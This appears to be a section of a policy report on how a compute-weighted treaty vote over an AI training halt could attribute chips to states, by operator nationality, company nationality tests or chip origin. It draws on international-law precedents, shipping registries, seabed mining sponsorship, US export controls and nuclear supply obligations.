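
A nationality rule follows the company behind a chip rather than the building around it:

state's compute = sum over the state's companies of (H100e held by each company, in any country)

To use this formula, the members would have to decide what counts as a company holding a chip, because the owner, operator, user and lender may be four different firms. They would also need a test for which state a company belongs to, since a company can register in one country, keep its managers in another and have shareholders all over the world. Changing either definition can move votes between states even if no chips move.

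### Owner, operator, user or financier

At Stargate UAE, the state that gets the votes depends on which company is counted. G42 is the likely owner, so counting by owner would probably give the votes to the UAE, as a location rule would. Counting by operator or user would give them to the United States.

Ownership is easier to prove than any other link between a company and its chips. Chips appear in purchase contracts, customs papers and company accounts, and tax authorities already check how companies write off the value of their equipment. But an owner that has rented out its chips for several years cannot train a model on them during that time, and it may have no staff at the site.

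The operator runs the machines from day to day, knows which customers have which chips, and can cut a customer off. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proposals to use operators as record-keepers and enforcers of AI rules. A government that had to make its companies observe a halt would send its orders to the operator. The treaty would need to define "operator" strictly, because the term is often also used for a company that only supplies space, power and cooling for its customers' servers and cannot log in to them. For a vote about training, the operator should be the company that decides which jobs run on the chips and can stop them.

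Counting chips by user comes closest to measuring what a halt restricts, since the user is the company that would train the next model. However, use is hard to track because a large cloud has many customers, their contracts are secret, and their use changes by the hour. The halt would also distort the count. A developer that had to stop training might give up its rented chips, and its home state would lose votes because the developer had complied.

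Financiers have the weakest claim. A lender can seize the chips if the borrower defaults, but until then it cannot use them or stop others from using them. Counting by lender would divide the chips in Mistral's French data center among the home states of seven banks, and the votes would shift whenever Mistral refinanced the loan.

That leaves the owner and the operator. They are usually the same company in the hyperscalers' own data centers, so choosing between them would not change how most of the world's compute is counted. Where they differ, it seems better to count chips by the operator's nationality, because the operator could start a training run as soon as the halt ended.

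### Leases and special-purpose companies

Long leases make it harder to distinguish owning a chip from using it. If a chip has a useful life of five years, a developer that rents it for four, with an option to buy it at the end, is in nearly the same position as an owner, unlike a customer that rents it for a month. Accountants have long treated these two kinds of lease differently, and a treaty could do the same by counting a chip for the tenant's state if the lease covers most of the chip's life.

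Whatever the threshold, some companies would write leases that fall just short of it. If the treaty set it at 75 percent of a chip's life, a tenant could sign for 74 percent and add a cheap option to renew. But having no rule for leases would be worse, because a company could sell its chips to a foreign leasing firm and rent them back the same day. The company would keep running the same machines, while the voting weight moved to the leasing firm's home state.

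A special-purpose company is even harder to assign to a state, because it may have no staff of its own and no business apart from one data center. Suppose such a company owns 200,000 H100e, or about one percentage point of the total. An American fund holds 45 percent of its shares, an Emirati fund 35 percent and a Japanese bank 20 percent. The treaty could divide the compute in proportion, giving the United States 0.45 points, the UAE 0.35 and Japan 0.20. It could instead assign the whole point to the largest shareholder's state, the United States, but the Emirati fund could then move the point to the UAE by buying 6 percent of the company's shares from the American fund. If the treaty required a majority shareholder, the chips would not count toward any state's total, because no shareholder owns more than half the company.

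Attribution is also harder when companies own other companies. If a fund owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of a data center, the fund has only a 36 percent financial interest in the data center (0.6 × 0.6) but can control both. A treaty that attributed chips by financial interest would therefore give a different result from one that attributed them by control.

These shareholders may have no say over what the chips do. The data center's only tenant might own no shares, yet choose every job the chips run and guarantee the debt. Counting chips by operator would avoid the shareholder calculation if inspectors could see the contract that gives the tenant control.

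### Tests of a company's nationality

International law already has a rule for assigning companies to states, though courts developed it for diplomatic protection, in which a state may bring a claim on behalf of its company when another state injures it. The leading case is Barcelona Traction, named after a company founded under Canadian law that did its business in Spain. A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders and argued that Belgians held 88 percent of the shares.

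The International Court of Justice (1970) held that Belgium had no right to bring the claim. Under the traditional rule, a company belongs to the state under whose laws it was incorporated and where it has its registered office. The Court added that the company had a close and permanent connection with Canada, since it had been a Canadian company for more than 50 years, kept its accounts and share register there, and held its board meetings there for many years. Some governments protected a company only if its management or a large part of its shares was also in their country, but the Court found that no such test was generally accepted.

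The Court's reasons for rejecting the shareholders' nationality apply well to a vote. It saw no fair way to distinguish an owner of 1 percent from an owner of 90 percent. Shares in international companies are also widely scattered and often change hands, so several states could have competing claims. While a company exists, its shareholders have no right to its assets, so a Norwegian pension fund that holds Microsoft shares does not own any of Microsoft's chips.

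A treaty on compute could use any test its members agreed on, and incorporation alone would give some odd results. Tencent, one of China's largest cloud companies, shows how far the tests can diverge:

| Test | State for Tencent's parent company | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Britain, through its territory the Cayman Islands | Companies can choose where to register |
| Headquarters | China | Managers may work in several countries |
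| Ultimate parent | Depends on the test used for the parent | Needs a second test |
| Shareholder control | None clearly; the largest shareholder has long been the Dutch investor Prosus | Shares change hands, and most companies have no majority owner |

Alibaba's parent company is also registered in the Cayman Islands. If the treaty counted chips by where the parent company is registered, it could therefore credit Britain with a good part of the roughly 5 percent of world compute that Chinese companies own. If it instead went by the subsidiary that directly owns the chips, and that subsidiary was registered in China, the same chips would count for China.

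Applying the test to subsidiaries would affect American companies more. If Microsoft held its chips in Ireland through an Irish subsidiary, they would count for Ireland. If every company held its chips through a local subsidiary in each host country, the nationality rule would produce almost the same count as a location rule. To produce a different count, the rule would have to attribute chips to the ultimate parent company and specify how to determine which state that company belongs to.

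The United Nations International Law Commission tried to deal with companies that have little connection to their state of incorporation. Article 9 of its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection starts from incorporation but assigns a company to another state when all of these conditions hold:

- nationals of another state or states control the company;
- the company has no substantial business activities in the state of incorporation;
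- its seat of management and its financial control are both in one other state.

Tencent's parent would probably count for China under this article, since it does little business in the Cayman Islands and its managers run it from Shenzhen. Proving that its financial control is also in China might still take some work, because the Commission did not define financial control by a percentage of shares or a list of decisions. If a company's management and financial control are in different states, it stays with its state of incorporation. That default gives every company exactly one state. Voting weights also require this, because counting a chip for two states would make the total larger than the world's compute.

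A simpler rule would count a company's chips toward the state where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The United States used this test in an export rule that has since been rescinded. The test gives the expected answer for the hyperscalers and the large Chinese companies, but it would still need a tiebreaker for companies that spread their senior managers across countries.

### American operators abroad

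The best evidence on how often the operator and the host belong to different states comes from Richardson and colleagues, who compiled a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about government-backed or "sovereign" computing projects in each of 193 countries, then read the sources and searched further where Perplexity found nothing clear. They found projects in 123 countries, with a total reported investment of $360 billion. For each project, they recorded the operator, defined as a company that ran the data center or provided its cloud services, and the country of its headquarters.

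| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for nearly half of the investment, because their data centers are much larger than average. In 26 countries, all the investment that Richardson and colleagues could link to an American or Chinese operator was American. In eight, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, it was all Chinese. Only five countries had both.

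The count also depends on which company roles are included. When Richardson and colleagues counted American companies in any role, including sponsor, owner and hardware supplier, the American share of AI investment rose from 56 to 93 percent. A treaty that counted chips for the state of any company "involved" in a data center would give the United States almost all the chips outside China.

To estimate how much of the world's compute the American government could claim jurisdiction over, Richardson and colleagues started with a figure from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States. They then added 48 percent of the remainder:

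0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76, or 76 percent

With the AI share of 56 percent, the result is 80 percent. The US share of AI compute is higher in the customs data discussed earlier, at 72 percent, and China's is about 10 percent. If American companies operate 56 percent of the remaining 18 percent, the American total comes to about 82 percent. This calculation mixes different years and measures, but it suggests that counting by operator instead of location could give the United States roughly ten more percentage points, mostly at the expense of states in Europe, Asia and the Gulf.

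These estimates could be far off because some projects have no identified operator. If American companies ran all of those projects, their share of investment outside the United States would be 84 percent instead of 48, and the estimate of 76 percent would rise to 93. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for about 75 percent of the value, so Richardson and colleagues think their figure may be too low for existing data centers. But China publishes little about its data centers, and better Chinese data would probably lower the American share.

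Money is also an imperfect proxy for compute. A dollar buys more construction in a country with cheap labor, large buyers get discounts on chips, and many projects have no reported investment figure. The dataset includes planned data centers that companies may never build, and about 12 percent of the projects had already met serious delays, cancellations or other setbacks. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the announcement of Stargate UAE. The study's default list of American operators also includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power for other companies' servers. The study is good evidence that a state can host a lot of compute that foreign companies run, but its dataset can't be used to allocate votes because more than a third of the money has no known operator.

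### Liberia and Panama in 1959

Governments have disagreed before over whether to count private property by where it is registered or by who owns it. The International Court of Justice addressed that dispute in a 1960 advisory opinion, *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization*. The founding treaty of the organization, now called the International Maritime Organization, reserved at least eight of the committee's 14 seats for "the largest ship-owning nations".

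At the first election, in January 1959, the delegates had a list ranking members by the tonnage registered under their flags. Liberia was third and Panama eighth. Foreign companies owned much of the two countries' tonnage and had registered it there for the lower taxes and lighter rules. The delegates voted on each country in turn and rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9. They elected the countries in ninth and tenth place instead.

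Britain argued that the ships had to belong to the country in reality, and that Liberia and Panama could contribute little to maritime safety. The United States replied that the committee could not leave out two countries that together had 15 percent of the world's active fleet. Norway later offered the Court a precise alternative:

national tonnage = tonnage under the flag − foreign-owned tonnage under the flag + nationals' tonnage under other flags

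The same correction would turn a count of chips by location into a count by nationality. In the earlier example, A's companies owned 60 units of compute and kept 15 of them in B, so A and B each hosted 45. Norway's method adds 15 to A and subtracts 15 from B, which gives the count by owner of 60 for A and 30 for B. The arithmetic is easy, but it requires knowing the nationality of every owner.

The Court decided by nine votes to five that the election had broken the treaty, because "the largest ship-owning nations" meant those with the most registered tonnage. It argued partly from consistency. The organization had used registered tonnage to decide when its treaty came into force and to choose Japan and Italy for its Council. Four days after rejecting Liberia, the organization also adopted a budget that charged members mainly by registered tonnage, so Liberia would pay for tonnage that had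 not counted toward a seat. Shipping treaties since 1910 had likewise treated a ship as belonging to the state that registered it.

The Court also reasoned that registered tonnage was certain and easy to apply, while the nationalities of shareholders and other beneficial owners would be difficult to catalogue, determine and measure. Britain's own delegate had said during the debate that looking at shareholders would be too complicated. Finally, the committee needed the cooperation of the flag states, which had jurisdiction over the ships.

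Two of the five dissenting judges published their reasons. Klaestad (1960), in *Dissenting Opinion of President Klaestad*, argued that an election implies a choice, so the delegates could decide that Liberia and Panama lacked the "important interest in maritime safety" that the treaty also required. He took no position on whether to count ships by flag or by owner. Moreno Quintana (1960) did take a position in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana*, writing that registering ships and owning a merchant fleet are different things, and that a fleet should reflect the needs of a country's own economy. He thought a genuine link had to connect a ship's owner with its flag.

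The majority's practical argument applies only partly to compute. Shipping had *Lloyd's Register*, a published list that no delegate disputed, but no such list exists for AI chips, so counting them by any rule would require new records. A company's place of registration, the nearest equivalent of a flag, also gives a government less power over chips in another country than the Court assumed a flag state had over its ships. The opinion still illustrates a problem with treaties that allocate power by ownership without defining it. The delegates chose the definition after seeing who would benefit, and the dispute reached an international court within weeks of the organization's first election.

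### Reincorporating for votes

The shipping industry also shows how owners respond when only registration counts. *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) reports that more than 70 percent of the world's merchant fleet, by carrying capacity, now sails under open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships. States tried to limit the practice by requiring a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state in the 1958 Convention on the High Seas and the later UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but neither convention defines the term. In a case about the tanker *Saiga*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states could not use the requirement to challenge a ship's registration.

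Under an incorporation test, chip owners could also shift votes between states by reincorporating. Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, so if its parent company reincorporated in a small member state, that state would have about a quarter of the votes. Under a location rule, a company would have to move chips or build new capacity to shift votes.

Reincorporating a parent company is still a much bigger step than reflagging a ship. It usually requires shareholder approval, can trigger large tax bills and would anger the government the company was leaving. The International Law Commission's commentary also treats a company that reincorporates abroad as a new legal person, so its contracts and licenses might not carry over. It would be much easier for the company to set up a subsidiary in a friendly state, which could take only weeks, and transfer ownership of its chips to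 it without moving the parent. A treaty that assigned chips solely by where their direct owner was incorporated would count them for the friendly state.

Article 9 would cover the crudest cases, such as a subsidiary with no staff and only a mailing address. But it applies only if all its conditions hold, so a company could avoid it by making one of them fail. It could open a real sales and support office in the state of incorporation and argue that this was substantial business. It could also keep the subsidiary's managers in London and its financial control in New York, and the chips would still count toward the state of incorporation.

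A better defense could follow Article 10 of the same articles, which lets a state bring a claim for a company only if the company was its national continuously from the date of the injury to the date of the claim. The rules of a halt could likewise count a company for a state only if the company has had that state's nationality since the halt began. Applied literally, this rule would leave a company that had moved with no state, and removing its chips from the total would raise every other member's share. Continuing to count the company for its old state until after the vote would be better, although that state might no longer be able to control it.

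Most companies that use open registries want lower costs, and many of the registries are well run. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites Liberia and the Marshall Islands as respected registries that inspect ships through specialist firms and can remove ships that break the rules. Small states could probably supervise AI companies similarly, so the greater danger is a state that does not want to. Gabon authorized a company based in the UAE to run its registry in 2018, and by 2024 the registry was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage because of ships in the "dark fleet", which carries sanctioned oil and evades safety rules. A state that sold incorporation to AI companies during a halt might gain votes while giving those companies a home where nobody enforced the halt.

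### A government's power over its companies abroad

The main argument for a nationality rule is that governments can give their companies orders that apply abroad. International law recognizes this power alongside a state's power over its own territory. A home government can fine the parent company, prosecute its managers and seize its assets at home without the host country's permission.

The best-known American example is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires cloud and communications providers under American jurisdiction to comply with valid legal orders for data they possess or control, even if they store it abroad. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to give American investigators emails stored in Ireland. Richardson and colleagues note that China also has laws requiring its companies to provide data held abroad.

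The CLOUD Act supports only part of the case for a nationality rule. It covers data, so an order to stop a training run in Malaysia would need a different legal basis, such as export controls or a new law. The Act also applies to providers based on American jurisdiction rather than nationality, so it can cover a foreign company that does enough business in the United States. If a treaty used the same test, several states could claim the same cloud provider.

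Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a home government's orders take effect also depends on the company's cooperation and any agreements with the host. A European host might forbid an American company to obey an order from Washington, forcing the company to break one country's law or the other's. The home government can threaten most of the company's business, while the host can send police to the data center. A home government is therefore in a strong position to keep its companies' foreign chips idle, which requires only the companies' obedience, but in a much weaker position to restart them if the host objects.

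### Private chips and public votes

A government does not own a company's chips, even if it has full legal power over the company. Google's shareholders live in many countries, its managers have their own plans for AI, and they may disagree with the American government about whether a halt should end. A nationality rule would still count Google's chips toward the American government's voting weight, however that government voted.

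The International Court of Justice accepted this kind of counting in the 1960 case, when it agreed with the general view that "ship-owning nations" did not have to own the ships themselves. Ten years later, in Barcelona Traction, it was more cautious about treating private wealth as national wealth. Some lawyers had argued that a state could bring a claim whenever its nationals' foreign investments suffered, because those investments are part of the nation's economic resources. The Court replied that a host state does not insure another state's wealth, and that proving an investment belongs to a particular economy is sometimes very difficult.

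A more serious objection is that tying a government's voting weight to its companies gives those companies leverage over it. A developer that wanted to resume training could threaten to move its headquarters to a country whose government supported resuming. The home government would then risk losing influence over a decision about public safety, as well as the jobs and tax revenue at stake in any such dispute.

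The best reply is that a state's voting weight measures the compute it promises to hold back. States would sign the halt, and each would have to make its own companies obey. If the United States failed to restrain Google, the halt would fail, no matter who owned Google's shares. On this view, private chips count because the government is responsible for them. This supports attributing chips to a state that can control the operator, but gives little reason to attribute them to a state where the company is merely registered.

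Counting only government-owned chips would leave out nearly all the compute, though it would avoid the objection that companies are not states. It would also favor governments that own more of their industry and reward any government that nationalized its data centers before the vote. For example, the chips of China's state-owned telecom companies might count in full while Google's did not count at all. The members would also have to decide how much government ownership makes a chip public, which is no easier than deciding a company's nationality. G42 would be a difficult case, since a member of the UAE's ruling family controls it and Microsoft owns part of it.

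### The Seabed Authority's rule

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, already counts companies' investments when determining which states qualify for some seats on its Council. Four seats go to states chosen from the eight with the largest investments in seabed activities, made "either directly or through their nationals", according to its *Indicative list of member states of the ISA* (2026).

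This is the closest precedent for a nationality rule, but it requires much less accuracy than a compute-weighted vote would. The Authority only has to identify the eight states that have invested most, and an error matters only if it moves a state into or out of that group. Each elected member has one seat, however much its companies spent. In a compute-weighted vote, every misattributed chip would change the weights a little, and the largest holders would gain the most from a broad definition of "nationals".

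The seabed mining system uses more than place of registration to link companies to states. A company that wants to mine needs a state to sponsor it. The International Seabed Authority's *Effective Control Discussion Paper* (2023) quotes the rule that if another state or its nationals effectively control the applicant, both that state and the state of nationality must sponsor it. The Authority's *Effective Control* (2025), quoting a 2011 advisory opinion, explains that the law of the sea requires a deliberate decision by the state to sponsor the company, in addition to nationality and control, and that no state has to make one.

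A halt treaty could borrow this idea by counting a company's chips only for a state that had formally accepted responsibility for the company's conduct. A government that wanted the votes would have to take on the duty to keep the chips idle, and it could face penalties if the company cheated. If no state accepted responsibility, the company's chips would carry no votes, but the halt would still have to cover them. If two states were responsible, the treaty would have to divide the weight between them, because joint sponsorship settles who must supervise a company but not how to share the votes.

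Sponsorship does not stop companies from choosing a state for its lenient rules. The 2011 opinion, as quoted by the International Seabed Authority (2022), warned that companies from rich countries might set up subsidiaries in developing countries to get lighter regulation. It called the result sponsoring states "of convenience", after the shipping term. Companies can also become very close to the states that sponsor them. Climate Home News' *Mining industry representatives join government delegations at UN talks* reports that Gerard Barron, who leads a Canadian mining company, attended the Authority's negotiations as a representative of Nauru, the Pacific island state that sponsors one of the company's licenses. Japan's delegation included seven representatives from each of its two state-backed seabed mining ventures. A small state whose voting weight came from one AI developer might find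 it hard to vote against that developer or refuse it a place in its delegation.

The requirement that both states sponsor a foreign-controlled company is meant to prevent this, but it depends on what "effective control" means. The Authority's members have discussed the term since 2014 without agreeing on a meaning. Some would look mainly at whether a state can regulate the company, which favors the state of incorporation, while others would look at who owns and directs it. In July 2026, the Netherlands and Canada's *Introductory note to the Standard on Effective Control* proposed a fixed order for examining the evidence, starting with whether the state of nationality has certain instruments in place. The Authority's legal and technical experts would have to complete every step and consider all the relevant facts before reaching a conclusion. That may suit a mining application, which experts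 can study for months, but a vote on lifting a halt would require the same judgment about every large chip operator in the world by the day of the count.

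## Counting chips by where they were designed and made

An origin rule ignores both the building and the company running the chips, and counts each chip for the state it came from:

state's compute = sum over chip models from that state of (number of chips in use × H100e per chip)

A chip's origin never changes after it leaves the factory, so a company could not shift votes by moving its chips abroad or selling them to a foreign subsidiary, as it could under the other two rules. Inspectors could also check the world total using production records from the few companies that design nearly all AI chips. But it is hard to decide where a chip comes from, because several countries contribute to almost every one.

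### The companies behind a chip

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips, but none has a factory that can make them. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom, another American company, turns that into a physical layout and places the orders with the manufacturer.

That manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan. It prints the circuits onto silicon wafers (fabrication), then packages the finished processors with stacks of very fast memory. Most of the memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and much of the rest from Micron in the United States. For the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, relies mainly on a Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, which has older ASML machines.

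The best figures are for designers. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives the computing power that the five largest shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025:

| Designer | State | Shipped (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | United States | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | United States | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | United States | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | China | 132,000 | 2.9% |

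American companies designed about 97 percent of this total, which covers one quarter's shipments rather than all the chips in use. The total leaves out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, so China's true share is probably somewhat higher. It also leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, which would add to the American share.

Applying other tests to the same shipments gives very different results:

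| Test of origin | State with the most votes | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's home state | United States | 97% |
| Fabrication and packaging | Taiwan | Up to 97% |
| Memory | South Korea | Most |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Nearly all |

Under the last test, the Netherlands could lift the halt alone, even though it has few AI chips on its territory and no large AI chip designer. No treaty would adopt that test, but it relies on the same reasoning as the others, that the chip would not exist without this state's contribution.

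The design test would also have to define where a chip was designed. Amazon's Trainium chips come from Annapurna Labs, a company founded in Israel that Amazon bought in 2015 and that still has engineers there. If the treaty counted chips by where the engineers work, Israel would have a claim to some of Amazon's. If it counted them by the nationality of the company that designed them, it would need one of the tests of company nationality that an origin rule seemed to avoid.

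### Taiwan's place in the treaty

Counting chips by where they were made instead of where they were designed would move almost all the votes from the United States to Taiwan, which most governments do not recognize as a state and which China claims as a province.

Leaving Taiwan out to satisfy China would raise China's share of the votes from 3 percent to almost 100, because the chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan would drop out of the total and Huawei's chips would make up nearly everything left. Treating Taiwan as part of China would also give China almost all the votes, and the United States would not accept either approach.

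Taiwan belongs to some international bodies under other names. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a category that does not require statehood. That organization normally decides by consensus, so membership did not give Taiwan power over the other members. But a compute-weighted body that counted chips by where they were fabricated would give Taiwan enough votes to decide everything.

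Monitoring Taiwan would be easier than giving it votes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ended Taiwan's membership in the early 1970s but has continued to inspect nuclear material there under an arrangement that includes the United States. Inspectors verifying a halt could likewise visit TSMC's factories in Taiwan even if the treaty left Taiwan's status unsettled.

The treaty would also have to specify whether to credit chips by the factory's location or its owner's nationality. TSMC has begun making Nvidia wafers in Arizona, and those chips would be credited to the United States under the first rule and to Taiwan under the second.

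### Dividing a chip by value added

Instead of choosing one stage, the treaty could divide each chip among the states that contributed to it, in proportion to the value each one added:

state's share of a chip = value added by the state's companies ÷ final price of the chip

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and Nvidia's chief executive has put its price at $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, production accounts for 18 percent of the price and Nvidia keeps the other 82 percent. High-bandwidth memory costs roughly $15 per gigabyte, so the B200's 192 gigabytes would cost about $2,900, or 8 percent of the price. That leaves 10 percent for fabrication, packaging and other parts.

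If all the memory were South Korean, all the other production were Taiwanese, and every American-designed chip had the same cost structure, the fourth-quarter shipments would give the United States about 80 percent of the votes, Taiwan 10, South Korea 8 and China 3. These shares are only an illustration. TSMC also buys Dutch, Japanese and American equipment, and a stricter calculation would move those payments from Taiwan's share to the shares of the supplying states.

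This method gives every contributor some share and greatly reduces the swing between the United States and Taiwan. But it measures how much a company can charge, which is a poor guide to how much the chip depends on that company. ASML's part might be worth a fraction of a percent of a chip's value, though TSMC could not make the chip without ASML's machines. Votes would also change with prices, even if the chips stayed the same. If Nvidia sold the B200 for $25,000, the American share of each chip would fall from 82 to 74 percent. The method is also hard to apply to Google's TPUs, because Google has mostly kept them for itself and there is no ordinary market price from which to calculate the value of its design work.

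American export rules already require a similar calculation. Under *Part 734* of the regulations issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a foreign-made product generally becomes subject to American controls if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned countries. Companies must do this calculation themselves and keep a record of the method. So a value test is workable, at least for physical parts with invoices. However, the American test sets a threshold and doesn't divide a product's value among countries, so a product with 26 percent controlled American parts is as fully subject to the rules as one with 90 percent.

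### The foreign direct product rule

The United States already claims legal authority over most of the world's AI chips because of where their technology comes from. Its export regulations cover all American-origin items "wherever located", and the foreign direct product rule extends them to many items that other countries make. An AI chip falls under the rule if it meets three conditions:

1. The chip, or the computer containing it, is on the American list of controlled advanced computing items.
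2. It is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is.
3. The seller knows that it is going to any destination in the world.

The third condition is nearly always met, so whether the rule applies depends mostly on the second. TSMC uses American machines and design software, which brings an Nvidia chip from Taiwan under American rules even if it goes straight to Malaysia. The rule would also cover a chip that a European company designed and TSMC made. By its terms, it could even cover Huawei's chips if SMIC made them with American equipment. If the treaty used this legal claim as its test of origin, the United States would have close to 100 percent of the votes, more than under the design test.

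The claim is much weaker than ownership. BIS states that an item can be subject to the regulations without needing a license. Its officials can inspect chips abroad, but they must coordinate with other American agencies and, as far as possible, respect the host country's laws. No other state has to accept the United States' definition of which chips it may regulate.

### The H200 rule

Licenses can attach detailed conditions to a chip, as the January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 to China illustrates. BIS previously presumed it would deny such licenses. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026), BIS now reviews them case by case if the chip has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An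 H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

The seller must show that the sale will not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that banned users cannot reach the chips remotely. The seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the cap can apply to total performance as well as the number of chips.

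That cap limits relative compute. If American customers receive 200,000 chips, Chinese customers may receive at most 100,000, or a third of the combined total. Under a location or nationality rule, a similar cap would let the United States limit how quickly China's voting weight could grow. Origin states would therefore have some influence over the count even if the treaty did not count chips by origin.

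Few chips have reached China under the rule. In July, the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). When deliveries began, the Chinese government required its own import licenses (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026), so the buyer's government, like the origin state, can refuse a sale. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China after $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). At $25,000 each, that would be fewer than 100,000 chips, or about half a percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

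### Conditions that follow a chip abroad

In November 2026, BIS extended its controls to cover what happens to chips after they leave the United States or Taiwan. Until then, a Chinese company that could not lawfully import certain chips could often rent them in a third country. The new rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center worldwide that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, a very small part of a frontier training cluster.

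Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control also covers later changes in use. If a Malaysian data center buys chips for local customers and later rents a large block of them to a Chinese company, it may need an American license for the change, even if it bought the chips from someone else. The data center can't avoid the rule by arguing that American parts make up only a small share of its servers' value. The rule also formally removes most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule.

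These controls use all three ways of attributing a chip. The United States bases its claim on the chip's origin, then decides what to restrict by the user's nationality and the chip's location. Even the state with the strongest origin claim therefore does not treat origin as enough to decide who controls a chip. The same November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-headquartered buyers there. Guidance from May 2026 had already confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licenses wherever they operate, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

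### Nuclear obligations

Suppliers' claims also follow their products in nuclear trade, where the practice is older and better developed. Australia exports uranium only to countries that have agreed to conditions on its use. The uranium carries an "obligation" to Australia as long as it remains usable in nuclear activities, whoever owns it and wherever it goes. American agreements work similarly and can also cover material that foreign reactors produce with American equipment, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips from factories that use American machines.

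Operators record the obligations in their accounts, along with the quantity and type of material, and national authorities report the totals to the supplier state. Uranium from different mines is indistinguishable once a plant mixes it, so operators assign the obligations proportionally. If a plant mixes 60 tonnes of uranium with Australian obligations and 40 tonnes without, 60 percent of the output carries Australian obligations.

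Companies can also exchange obligations without moving any uranium. Suppose a plant in France has ten tonnes of uranium with Australian obligations, and a plant in the United States has ten tonnes of the same type without them. If the authorities involved agree, the plants can exchange the obligations and save the cost of shipping. The Australian obligations then apply to the ten tonnes in the United States instead.

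Origin would be easier to record for chips than for uranium, because chips do not mix and can carry serial numbers. Turning obligations into votes would be harder, because a vote formula has to assign each chip to one state or split its weight among several. Uranium mined in Australia and enriched in the United States can carry obligations to both countries, and both can then have a say over it.

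The supplier gets a right of consent, so the holder typically needs its permission to send the material to another country, enrich it to 20 percent or more, or reprocess it after use. The United States also requires the right to demand its material and equipment back if the recipient explodes a nuclear device. These rights don't give the supplier extra votes at the IAEA. The agency's statute reserves some seats on its Board of Governors for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials, but each of those members has one vote.

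Nuclear obligations also rest on agreements that the recipient state has signed, while the United States imposes its chip rules unilaterally. A halt treaty could base chip rules on consent too, by having members accept the chip suppliers' conditions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a similar proposal, under which only states that comply with international safeguards on frontier AI could import advanced chips. He argues that the AI supply chain suits such an agreement because many of its steps have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear good. Access to chips would give states a reason to join and comply, and the proposal does not require weighting votes by where chips were designed or made.

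### What a supplier controls after the sale

The case for giving votes to origin states depends on what they can do to a chip that someone else already has. As with Stargate UAE, they can cut off new chips, replacement parts and software updates. Those are serious threats to a developer that wants to keep up with its competitors. But chips already running will keep running, and so will existing copies of the software.

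Smuggled chips are the clearest evidence that the country where a chip was designed may not control it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that data from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, indicate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If that figure describes the power of whole data centers, and an H100 with its share of the cooling and other equipment draws about 1,400 watts, it equals roughly a million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute. The United States had forbidden these exports, but it had no way to switch the chips off.

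The November rule has the same limitation. Data centers that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license or they will "face future export restrictions". That threat could work well against a Malaysian cloud company that needs new Nvidia chips every year, but much less well against one that already has all the chips it wants. BIS might also try to prosecute, though Morrison Foerster calls BIS's legal claims about earlier deployments contestable.

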